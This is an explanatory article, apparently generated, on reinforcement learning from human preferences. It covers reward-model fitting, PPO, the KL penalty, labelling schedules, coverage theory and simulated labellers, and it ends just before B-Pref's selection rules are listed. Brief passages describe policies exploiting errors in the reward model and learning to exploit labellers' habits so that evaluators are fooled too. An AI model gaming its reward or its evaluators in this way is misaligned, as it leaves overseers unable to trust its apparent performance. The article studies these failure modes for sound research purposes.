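# Learning reward models from human comparisons: how data collection shapes the trained policy

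## How comparisons become a reward model and then a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the reward as a formula, such as one based on the score in a video game. Nobody has a formula for a good summary of a news article or for a robot that clears a table sensibly, but most people can compare two attempts and tell which is better. Reinforcement learning from human preferences uses these judgments. People compare pairs of samples, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each sample a score. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to earn high scores. For language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

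Researchers tried versions of this in the early 2010s, on small problems with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended it to deep neural networks. They trained simulated robots and Atari players while people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Later work, including work on language models, keeps most of their design.

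Unlike in most machine learning, the training data here change as the model learns, because the policy produces the behaviour that people judge. Their judgements shape the reward model, and the reward model changes the policy, which may then behave in ways that nobody has judged. The choice of what to show people, and when, can therefore affect the final policy a good deal. A reward model can also predict people's choices accurately on the samples in its dataset and still train a bad policy, because the policy ends up producing behaviour that the dataset doesn't cover. Experimenters therefore have to measure both accuracy on comparisons and the quality of the trained policy.

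### One turn of the loop

Christiano and colleagues keep two networks going at once. The policy turns an observation into an action. The reward model turns an observation and an action into a number (for Atari, it looks at the last four frames). Training then goes round like this:

1. Run the policy in its environment and record the trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions that it produces.
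2. Cut short segments out of the trajectories and pair them up.
3. Show a person one pair as two video clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
4. Fit the reward model to the answers collected so far.
5. Score the policy's new experience with the reward model, update the policy to earn more, and go back to the start.

In practice these steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while the labellers work. The experimenters record a tie as half a vote for each clip and discard "can't tell" answers.

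The two clips usually start from different situations, since the method does not assume that anyone can reset the environment to a chosen state. This could confuse a labeller, for example when one clip shows a player with three lives left and the other shows a player with one. Contractors therefore had written instructions to judge only what happens in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. They needed three to five seconds for an average comparison.

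The policy starts out random, so the first clips show only flailing. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robotics labels at this stage. On Atari, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes over its first labels before training the policy, because a policy trained against an untrained reward model may learn bad behaviors that later training never corrects.

### From answers to scores

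Write r for the number that the reward model gives to one timestep, and R(A) for the sum of those numbers over segment A. The reward model predicts the labeller's choice with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap R(A) − R(B). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two ratings to calculate the chance that one player beats the other.

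Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened. For one comparison it is

loss = −[ μ(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

where μ(A) is 1 if the labeller picked A, 0 if the labeller picked B, and ½ after a tie.

Suppose segment A has three timesteps with learned rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and segment B has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The sums are 1.0 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the formula gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47, and the update raises the rewards in A and lowers those in B, in proportion to the remaining error of 38%. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 0.97 and the update goes in the opposite direction, in proportion to the larger error of 62%. If the labeller calls a tie, the update moves the two sums closer together.

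The answer doesn't show which moment of A was the good one, so the loss pushes the scores of all three timesteps up equally. Only further comparisons, in which similar moments appear alongside different ones, can separate their contributions. The scores also come from one network with shared weights, so an update on A changes the score of everything that resembles A. Several hundred answers can therefore supply a reward for millions of timesteps, but answers about one kind of behaviour can also distort the score of another kind that no labeller has seen.

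Adding 1 to every reward in the example raises both sums by 3, so the gap stays at 0.5 and the prediction doesn't change. This means comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the learned rewards to a mean of zero and rescale them to a constant standard deviation (1 for the robots, 0.05 for Atari) before using them to train the policy. Otherwise, the size of the rewards would drift each time the reward model changed.

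They also train several reward models rather than one, three by default. Each gets its own random resample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and the policy's reward is the average of the three after separate normalisation. Averaging smooths out some of the individual errors. The ensemble has a second use, which is to show where the reward models disagree, and the 2017 method sends the labeller the pairs on which they disagree most. (The paper's own tests found that this selection rule sometimes hurt.)

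The last correction deals with careless answers. Under the plain formula, a labeller almost never picks the worse clip when the gap is large, but people sometimes hit the wrong key however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9 × P + 0.05. In the example, 62% becomes 61%, but the correction matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, one wrong click produces a loss of about 10 under the plain formula, enough to pull the scores a long way towards fitting the mistake. Under the corrected formula, the loss is about 3.

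*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, tested a related correction that softens the recorded answers instead of the predictions. The correction barely helped against a simulated labeller with a 10% error rate. This is weak evidence about the 2017 version, however, because softening the answers doesn't cap the loss (the wrong click above would still have a loss of 9.5).

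### From scores to a policy: PPO

Once the reward model assigns a reward to every timestep, training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017).

A policy network gives each available action a probability. Training runs the policy and raises the probability of actions that worked out well. Judging how well an action worked out requires a baseline, because even a poor move may earn plenty of reward in a good position. Another network, the value function, provides this baseline by estimating how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onwards. The advantage of an action is the reward it led to minus that estimate. If the estimate was 2.0 and the action led to 2.6, the advantage is +0.6, so training makes the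 action more probable.

The simplest algorithms of this family take one small step per batch of experience and then throw the batch away. Taking many steps on the same batch would save data, but the advantages describe the policy that gathered the batch, and they mislead once the policy has moved far from it. Schulman and colleagues note that such repeated steps often produce destructively large changes. PPO therefore keeps track of the probability ratio, the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the batch was gathered, and maximises the average over the batch of

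min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2.

If the action with advantage +0.6 had a probability of 0.25, raising it to 0.30 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the objective to 0.72. Raising it further gains nothing, because the clipped term stays at 0.72 and the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. For an action with a negative advantage, the gain stops once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. These limits keep the policy from moving far on one batch. Taking the minimum also preserves the full penalty when an update makes a bad action more probable. With a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of −0.6, the objective counts −0.9 rather than the clipped −0.72, so the policy still has an incentive to undo the mistake.

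Clipping does the most to keep training stable. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each, on a scale where the random starting policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clipping parameter ε set to 0.2. Without clipping or any other limit on policy updates, it was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

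The 2017 preference paper used A2C (advantage actor-critic) for Atari and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) for the robots, rather than PPO, which came out the same year. TRPO has the same aim as PPO but sets a hard limit on how far each update may move the policy, and it is harder to implement. Later versions of the method replaced both with PPO. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) rebuilt it this way in *PEBBLE* as a baseline called Preference PPO, and B-Pref does the same.

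All of these algorithms learn from fresh samples, which suits a reward model that changes whenever new labels arrive. A state that scored 0.4 yesterday may score 0.1 today. PPO gathers a batch, scores it with the current reward model, uses it for a few passes and discards it, so outdated scores have little effect. An off-policy algorithm such as SAC (soft actor-critic) stores its experience and reuses it many times, so it needs far less interaction with the environment. But the stored rewards come from older reward models, so SAC learns from a mixture of contradictory scores. Lee, Smith and Abbeel avoid this in PEBBLE by rescoring all the stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

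TRPO relies on its limit on step size to keep the policy exploring, but Christiano and colleagues found that this can fail when the reward changes, even with fresh samples. They added a bonus for varied choices, which was the only TRPO setting they changed.

### The same loop for language models

A language model is a policy too. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same loop to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each prompt, they sampled four responses and asked a person to pick the best. Choosing among four lets the person compare more responses for each prompt they read. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with four terms in the denominator instead of two. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new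 final layer, because judging text requires understanding language.

With language models, the labeller reads a whole response rather than a clip, and the reward model gives it a single score. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the method behind ChatGPT, which first trains the model to imitate human demonstrations, then fits a reward model, and then runs PPO in very short episodes. Each episode consists of a prompt, the policy's response and its score.

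The main addition is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. PPO maximises

score of the response − β × log( probability under the policy / probability under the starting model )

The logarithm, averaged over responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the starting model would write a certain response once in a million attempts and the policy now writes it once in a thousand, the logarithm is 6.9. With β at 0.02 the penalty is 0.14, which is small compared with a reward that Ziegler and colleagues normalise to a standard deviation of 1. With β at 2 the penalty would be 13.8, which would keep the policy very close to the starting model.

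Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style. β needs some tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the report on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, people gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 and at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Two runs with the same β can also drift by quite different amounts, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the drift and adjusted β automatically to meet it, by at most 2% per update.

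Many language-model projects don't loop back to collect more comparisons as the policy changes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) describe the usual practice as a serial process in which developers collect preferences, train the reward model, and then optimise the policy against it without updating it. The policy's text shifts during that last stage, so the reward model may become inaccurate on it. Ziegler and colleagues tried both the serial version and a looping one, in which labelling continued during PPO and they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a fresh final layer and all the labels collected so far. Looping keeps the reward model up to date but makes the system much more complicated, and the system has to pause when the labellers fall behind.

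### What the designer has to decide

The open-source library *imitation* (2022) contains a clean version of the 2017 algorithm, and its documentation page, *Preference Comparisons*, lists each of the choices as a setting.

| Decision | In the 2017 experiments | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour people see | The policy in training, random at first | `trajectory_generator`: the policy in training, or a fixed dataset |
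| When they see it | Robots: a quarter of labels before training, the rest at a falling rate | `initial_comparison_frac`, `query_schedule` |
| Which pairs | Ten candidate pairs for each one shown; the ensemble's largest disagreements win | `fragmenter`: random by default, disagreement as an option |
| Clip length | Robots: 1.5 seconds. Atari: 1.7 seconds (25 timesteps) | `fragment_length`: 100 timesteps by default |
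| How many labels | People gave 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game | `total_comparisons` |
| Who answers | Mostly contractors, with a program as a comparison | `preference_gatherer`: a program only |

The schedule sets how a fixed number of comparisons is spread over the training run. The imitation library's worked example splits 200 comparisons into rounds of 20, 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25. The first 20 show an untrained policy. After that the rounds shrink, so that the reward model becomes useful early and still gets some data on what the policy does later. For the same reason, the labelling rate in the 2017 robotics schedule halves after two million frames.

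The `imitation` library can also generate a share of the trajectories, set by `exploration_frac`, by switching between the policy and random actions. This shows labellers states that the policy alone would avoid. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, discarding older ones to give enough weight to the policy's recent behaviour. The library has a similar optional limit, but it keeps all labels by default.

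Some choices are made implicitly as part of others. The library's random clip-cutter takes fixed-length clips from within single episodes, so moments near the start and end of an episode appear in fewer clips, and episodes shorter than one clip are never used. Longer clips give the labeller more context but make both problems worse. The library also has a setting for the assumed share of random answers, which defaults to zero rather than the 10% used in 2017. Two groups can both report using "the 2017 method" and differ on most of these points, which could help explain why their results disagree.

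### Measuring the policy that comes out

To test whether any of these choices helps, experimenters need a measure of performance that the policy has no access to during training. They usually get one by taking a task that already has a reward function and hiding that function. A simulated labeller, a program that compares the hidden reward of the two clips, answers the questions. B-Pref also offers labellers that make mistakes, declare ties or give less weight to the start of a clip. After training, the experimenters calculate the policy's true return, which is the total hidden reward it collects.

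Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so B-Pref divides by what the same kind of algorithm earns when it trains on the hidden reward directly:

normalised return = average return of the preference-trained policy / average return of a policy trained on the true reward

If a walking robot earns 720 after learning from comparisons and 900 after learning from the true reward, its normalised return is 0.8. For some robot-arm tasks, B-Pref uses the success rate instead. The denominator depends on the optimiser. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee, Smith and Abbeel compare PEBBLE with SAC trained on the true reward, and Preference PPO with PPO trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched its reference on three locomotion tasks, while Preference PPO, with as many or more, did not match its own. A weak reference would inflate the normalised return of either method. The normalised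 return can also exceed 1, because a learned reward sometimes guides the policy better than the true reward does, as happened on some of the 2017 tasks.

Hiding the reward from the policy is hard because the environment can reveal it indirectly. Many simulated tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, and the policy can learn from this alone that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also dropped a penalty for strong motor forces from the robots' reward, because a person watching a clip can't see forces. By default, the imitation library doesn't allow training on episodes of varying length, because their length can also reveal information about the reward.

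Most language tasks have no hidden reward function to recover. To test their method, Ziegler and colleagues created one by using a classifier of positive and negative product reviews in place of human labellers. They found that 20,000 to 60,000 answers from the classifier trained the policy nearly as well as direct access to its scores. For their real tasks, they could evaluate policies only by asking people which of two models wrote the better text. They warn that this is risky when the evaluators come from the same pool as the labellers, since a policy that has learned to exploit the labellers' habits will also do well with the evaluators.

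## What theory says a set of comparisons must contain

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that pairwise data can reveal only reward differences. Some parts of a reward function therefore cannot be learned from comparisons, however many people answer, while others can be learned only if the comparisons include pairs that bear on them.

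### What no comparison can settle

Adding a constant c to every timestep's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't determine c. This doesn't matter if every episode lasts T steps, because each policy's return rises by c × T and the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the policy can end the episode, a run of L steps gains c × L, so a positive c gives the policy an incentive to keep going and a negative c gives it an incentive to stop.

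Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and the episode ends when it does. One policy gets there in 20 steps and earns a total reward of 10. Another wanders for 100 steps and earns 2. Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step changes the totals to 14 and 22, so wandering now earns more (the order flips once the constant exceeds 0.1). Both reward functions fit every comparison between clips of equal length equally well. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to a mean of zero, which picks one constant, but nothing guarantees that it is the right one.

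Comparisons between clips of different lengths could in principle determine the constant c, because the longer clip's sum includes c more times. This only works if labellers judge a clip by its total reward. Someone who watches a two-second clip and a four-second clip may well judge average quality instead.

The same constant lets early endings leak information about the task, so Christiano and colleagues removed them. If a hopping robot's episode stops when it falls, a reward model that has learned nothing but happens to output +0.1 at every step will train the robot to stay upright, and the experimenter will credit the comparisons. On the robot tasks, they replaced the early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. On Atari, the game still restarted after a loss, but the agent wasn't told, so training treated the game as one continuous episode. These changes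 also make the constant harmless.

For language models, the undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt. This does little harm, because the policy chooses only the response, not the prompt. The reward model also scores each response once, so the constant is added once regardless of the response's length.

A dataset can also leave part of the reward undetermined by accident. If both clips in every pair show a robot on its feet, the reward for falling never affects the network's predictions of which clip people prefer. The network will still score a fall, but that score comes from what it learned about upright robots, and ten thousand more pairs of the same kind won't correct it.

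### How much one answer is worth

Write g for the score gap between A and B, and p for the probability that the labeller picks A. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to g is 1 − p if the labeller picks A and −p if the labeller picks B. Fisher information, the usual measure of how sharply data pin down an unknown quantity, is the average square of that derivative:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

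An answer that everyone could have predicted provides very little information. The last column below shows the same calculation under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random.

| Chance of picking A, before random answers | Score gap | Information per answer | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0014 |

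If people compare the same two responses n times and prefer one with probability p, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is roughly 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)). With a hundred answers, the standard error is about 0.2 when p is 50% and about 1 when p is 99%. It takes about 25 answers at 99% to provide as much information as one at 50%. Careless clicks make easy pairs even less informative, because a surprising answer is then more likely to be a mistake.

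It would be a mistake to conclude that labellers should see only near-ties. Two identical clips give even odds and teach nothing. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use the full expression for the information in a dataset, which is the sum over all pairs of

p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

where z lists the differences between the two items, feature by feature. For identical clips z is zero. The best pairs are close in overall score but far apart in their features, like a fast, wobbly run against a slow, steady one.

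The developers of InstructGPT had people rank several responses, then split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. A ranking of four gives six pairs, but these carry less information than six separate comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting a reward model to the pairs converges on the right reward, but that fitting each ranking as a whole gives a less variable estimate when data are plentiful.

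### Choosing pairs in advance

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to get the most information from a fixed number of measurements. Suppose a reward has two unknown weights, one for speed and one for balance. Each pair differs by one unit in only one of the two features, and either option is about equally likely to be preferred. With 100 comparisons, using 90 for speed and 10 for balance gives estimated weights with variances of about 0.044 and 0.4, respectively. Using 50 for each gives a variance of about 0.08 for both.

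D-optimal design minimises the volume of the joint confidence region, which here means maximising the product of the two counts. That product is 2,500 for the even split and 900 for the uneven one. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predictions, which is 0.08 for the even split and 0.4 for the uneven one. The even split is better on both criteria. With thousands of features the calculation is harder, but the aim is still to spread the comparisons over every direction in which the reward could vary.

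Zhao and Jun object that these criteria depend only on the width of a confidence interval, not on where it lies. An interval from 1 to 5 for a pair's gap is wide, but the better item is already clear, whereas an interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrow and leaves the order open. They therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its gap, which directs more labels to close pairs. This suits their goal of correctly predicting the preferred item in every pair of a fixed pool. It is less clearly right for training a policy, because picking the worse of two nearly equal responses barely lowers the return. Labeling more near-ties can therefore make the reward model more accurate without improving the return much.

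All these rules also require p and z, but in practice the designer has only a half-trained network's estimates of them. Neural networks change their features as they learn, so a design that looked balanced at the start may not stay balanced. People's answers also don't always provide as much information at even odds as the formula predicts. Christiano and colleagues discard "can't tell" answers, which presumably come most often from these pairs. If half the labellers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted gap is zero, so the pair looks maximally informative even though the disagreement is between people and no single reward describes it.

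Choosing uncertain pairs doesn't always help, even in theory. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that it can save comparisons on easier problems but may do no better than random choice on harder ones.

### A labeller who never errs

Many experiments use a simulated labeller that makes no mistakes. Each of its answers rules out every reward function that orders the pair the other way. The formula does not count this information, because it measures only how well the frequencies of noisy answers reveal the size of a gap. For this labeller p is 0 or 1 on every pair (ties aside), so p(1 − p) is zero and the formula wrongly gives every answer a value of zero.

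If a labeller makes no errors, the best question splits the remaining candidate reward functions in half. Suppose the reward is speed minus w times energy use, with w somewhere between 0 and 1. If clip A is faster by 0.5 and uses one more unit of energy, the labeller picks A exactly when w is below 0.5. A second question can split whichever half remains, and ten well-chosen questions narrow w to about a thousandth of its range. With noisy answers, halving the error takes about four times as many labels, however well the designer chooses the questions.

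Ensemble disagreement, the selection rule from 2017, is a rough version of this halving that uses a few trained networks in place of all the candidate reward functions. It works best when the networks disagree because of missing information that one answer can supply. When people give the answers, a 50% prediction may also mean that the person has no clear preference, so the savings may be smaller than those measured with an error-free program.

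An error-free labeller's answers also don't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward changes none of them. If a reward function fits all the answers, widening the gaps between its rewards always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so regularisation has to keep the gaps from growing indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues penalise large network weights and adjust the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

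### Coverage: where the policy ends up

So far the question has been how to estimate a reward. A policy also needs the estimate to be good in the right places. Coverage is how well the labelled data represents the behaviour that the optimised policy will produce. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a ratio:

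C = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / d_μ(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is how often the policy π is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and d_μ(s, a) is how often that happens in the data. The maximum is over all steps, states and actions. C equals 1 when the two frequencies match and is infinite if the policy does something the data never contain.

Suppose crawling makes up 1% of a robot's labelled data and walking makes up the rest, but the optimised policy crawls 90% of the time. An error in the reward for crawling then has a weight of 0.01 when the reward model is trained and 0.9 when the policy runs, which is 90 times as much. Held-out pairs drawn at random from the same data would barely reveal the error, because only about 2% of them include any crawling. A reward model that gets all of those wrong can still score 98%.

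Suppose walking truly earns 0.6 a step and crawling 0.2, but the reward model scores walking correctly and gives crawling 1.2. The behaviour in the dataset earns an average true reward of 0.596 a step. After optimisation, the reward model's average rises to 1.14 while the true average falls to 0.24. An equal error in the other direction, scoring crawling at −0.8, would have done no harm because the policy would have kept walking. The optimiser raises the probability of whatever the reward model overrates, so the rare, overrated behaviours in a dataset are the ones that matter.

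Drawing half of the same number of labels from crawling would cut C from 90 to 1.8. But nobody knows beforehand that the policy will crawl. Selecting queries by uncertainty alone doesn't solve this, since it may pick clips of behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

### Fixed datasets and pessimism

Several theorems give conditions under which a fixed dataset of comparisons is enough to train a good policy. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people answer by the Bradley–Terry rule. They fit the weights θ by maximum likelihood, the same procedure as minimising the cross-entropy loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

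‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where θ* is the true set of weights and n the number of comparisons. The subscript Σ carries most of the meaning. It stands for the average of z zᵀ over the dataset, so the bound controls the error only along feature differences that the labelled pairs contain. A large error can remain in a direction along which the pairs hardly ever differ.

A policy can choose an action because of that error. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any n above 1 there are problems on which always taking the highest-scoring action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. For example, an action that appears in only one comparison, against a rival whose true score is 1 higher, still wins 27% of the time. When it wins, the maximum-likelihood fit raises its score as high as the assumed limits allow, and the policy chooses it every time.

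Their remedy is pessimism, which marks down actions that are rare in the data. Under the same coverage condition, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea beyond weighted sums of features. They keep the set 𝓡 of all reward functions that explain the answers almost as well as the best one does, and then choose the policy π that maximises

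min over r in 𝓡 of [ J(π, r) − J(μ_ref, r) ]

J(π, r) is the return of policy π under reward r, and μ_ref is a reference distribution of trajectories, usually one that produced the data. Without the second term, the method would fail because the human answers determine only differences in reward, so every policy's worst case would include an arbitrary downward shift.

Suppose that, under the plausible rewards, a familiar policy scores between 0.5 and 0.7 above the reference, and an unfamiliar one between −0.4 and 2.0. A method that uses only the best-fitting reward may well estimate 0.6 for the familiar policy and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one, and choose the unfamiliar one. The pessimistic method compares the lowest plausible scores, 0.5 and −0.4, and chooses the familiar policy. It gives up some possible gains, but the dataset doesn't have to cover every policy. Zhan and colleagues show that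 their method can do nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover, using a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact version is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty used in language-model training for drifting from the starting model can serve the same purpose. It is a crude substitute because it measures distance from the starting model, not from the labelled data. If the labelled responses came from other models, the policy can stay close to the starting model and still produce text that no labeller has judged.

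Zhan and colleagues' coverage condition is satisfied if no whole trajectory is much more common under the target policy than in the data. This can be very strict. If the right action is twice as likely under the policy as in the data at each of 10 steps, the ratio for single steps may be only 2, but the ratio for the whole trajectory is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes coverage of whole trajectories as essential in this setting, citing a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues.

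Ren and Xie get by with the single-step ratio C. They first consider trajectories that carry one noisy total score each. After n such trajectories, with H steps in each, their pessimistic method falls short of the best policy by at most about

H² × √(C / n)

if one ignores logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on the H² or the 1/√n. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies the labels needed by 16. For comparisons in place of scores, they obtain the same dependence on H and C, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

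The two results seem to conflict, probably because they allow different kinds of reward. Zhan and colleagues allow rewards for a whole trajectory that can't be broken down into steps, while Ren and Xie's main result assumes a sum of per-step rewards and depends heavily on that assumption. Ren and Xie show that when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, any method may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, about a billion for 30 steps, even with good coverage. People who judge a robot by whether it finished the job may be using a reward close to this one.

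None of these theorems covers the neural reward models used in practice. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network. The more general theorems assume that the class of candidate rewards contains the true one and isn't too rich for the amount of data. No one can check the first condition for human judgement, and a large network may be so rich that the bound is too loose to use. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write that even for ordinary reinforcement learning, sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings. The direction of the effects should carry over to neural reward models, since poor coverage hurts any model that has to extrapolate to behaviour it wasn't trained on, but the exact rates probably won't.

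### Sampling from the policy in training

An alternative to pessimism, which keeps the policy near the existing data, is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why this can work without deliberate exploration. They mainly analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round the current policy writes two responses per prompt, a labeller picks one, and a DPO update on the new batch produces the next policy.

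Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the target policy. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within that distance (measured here by how much the responses vary in their features). After a batch of n comparisons, the new distance satisfies roughly

(new r)² = K × C(old r) / n

where K collects the other constants. A closer policy has better coverage, so its next batch is more informative, which brings the policy closer again.

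A general upper limit for C(r) is e²ʳ. Suppose coverage equals that limit, the starting distance is 3, and the batch size makes K/n equal to 0.01. The distance then falls to 2.0 after one round, and to 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over the next four. If all five batches had come from the starting policy, the same total number of labels would have left the distance at 0.90. Progress is guaranteed only if the batches are large enough. With a third as many labels per round, the first step gives 3.5, which is larger than the starting distance.

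For a target error ε, Kim and colleagues show that a learner restricted to the starting policy's samples can need on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where C is the coverage at the start. For an on-policy learner, C is multiplied only by a logarithm of 1/ε, and a separate 1/ε² term doesn't include C. Good coverage therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed to reach a small error, but the learner still needs a first batch large enough to start improving.

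Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage improves, Kim and colleagues can shrink the batches during the middle rounds and finish with a batch sized for the precision they want. They suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is bad, and again late in training. The 2017 schedule also collects more labels early, but its labeling rate keeps falling until the end.

They also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed G-optimal design, computed before training. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the starting policy's poor coverage no longer matters. But the design must be computed over the possible responses to every prompt, using known features. This is feasible for a short list of candidate responses but hard to imagine for free text.

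The theory assumes fixed features, Bradley–Terry answers and an unbiased labeller. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges on the labeller's preferences. Kim and colleagues say their techniques extend to other methods that collect on-policy batches, but they don't prove the result for a reward model followed by PPO. They test DPO on summarisation, with a larger reward model as the labeller. Five on-policy rounds clearly beat five passes over the first round's data, where passes after the first didn't help. But the on-policy runs also received about five times as many labels, so the gain could come from fresher samples, more labels or both.

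### Accurate scores that barely differ

Good coverage and an accurate reward model still don't guarantee that the policy learns at a useful speed. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if it scores that policy's samples almost alike. The reason is visible in the policy gradient. For a policy that chooses among a list of responses by softmax (each response has an adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability), the gradient for the logit of response y is

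π(y) × [ r(y) − average score under π ]

Suppose a policy writes a good response and a bad one equally often. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the gradient for the good response is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient is 0.0025. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, so their accuracy on this comparison is the same, but the first produces a gradient 100 times larger. A reward model that scores these two responses far apart could be better to train on, even if it makes a few mistakes elsewhere.

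What matters is the variance of the scores over the policy's own samples, which depends on both the policy and the reward model. If the policy produces the good response with a probability of one in ten thousand, the variance is small even when the scores of good and bad responses differ by 1. A batch of 256 samples will then contain no good response about 97% of the time. The same reward model may work well for a policy that produces good responses more often.

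Rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues do, is an easy partial fix. It enlarges gaps that are uniformly small, but it also enlarges the reward model's errors by the same factor, and it can't help when the batch contains nothing better to reinforce. Real optimisers such as PPO also normalise and clip their updates, so the hundredfold difference in the example won't carry over exactly to them.

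The result is a reason to include pairs of responses that both come from the current policy. Comparisons between a strong model's answers and a weak model's are easy to get right, and a reward model can do well on them by learning coarse differences that no longer appear among the policy's own samples. Experiments are needed to find out whether labels on finer differences spread the reward scores out more in practice, since people may find those pairs hard to judge and label them inconsistently.

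## Simulated-labeller experiments on which pairs to compare

Testing a selection rule takes many complete training runs, because two runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies. Comparing six rules over ten runs each, with 2,000 answers per run, would take 120,000 answers. At four seconds per answer, a typical speed for the contractors in 2017, a single task would take about 130 hours of labelling. A program can instead use the hidden reward to answer instantly.

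Most experiments on query selection for robots and games use simulated labellers, which are programs that compare clips using the same reward that later measures success. Their main weakness is that every pair is equally easy for the program. A rule that favours uncertain pairs will often pick two clips that people find hard to tell apart and may label slowly, inconsistently or not at all. The program's answers also never contain a misconception that many people share, because they come from the reward itself. For both reasons, simulated tests are more likely to overstate the value of a clever selection rule than to understate it.

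### The rules as algorithms

Every rule starts from a pool of candidate pairs, usually random clips from the policy's recorded experience. The benchmark B-Pref compares several ways of choosing from the pool:

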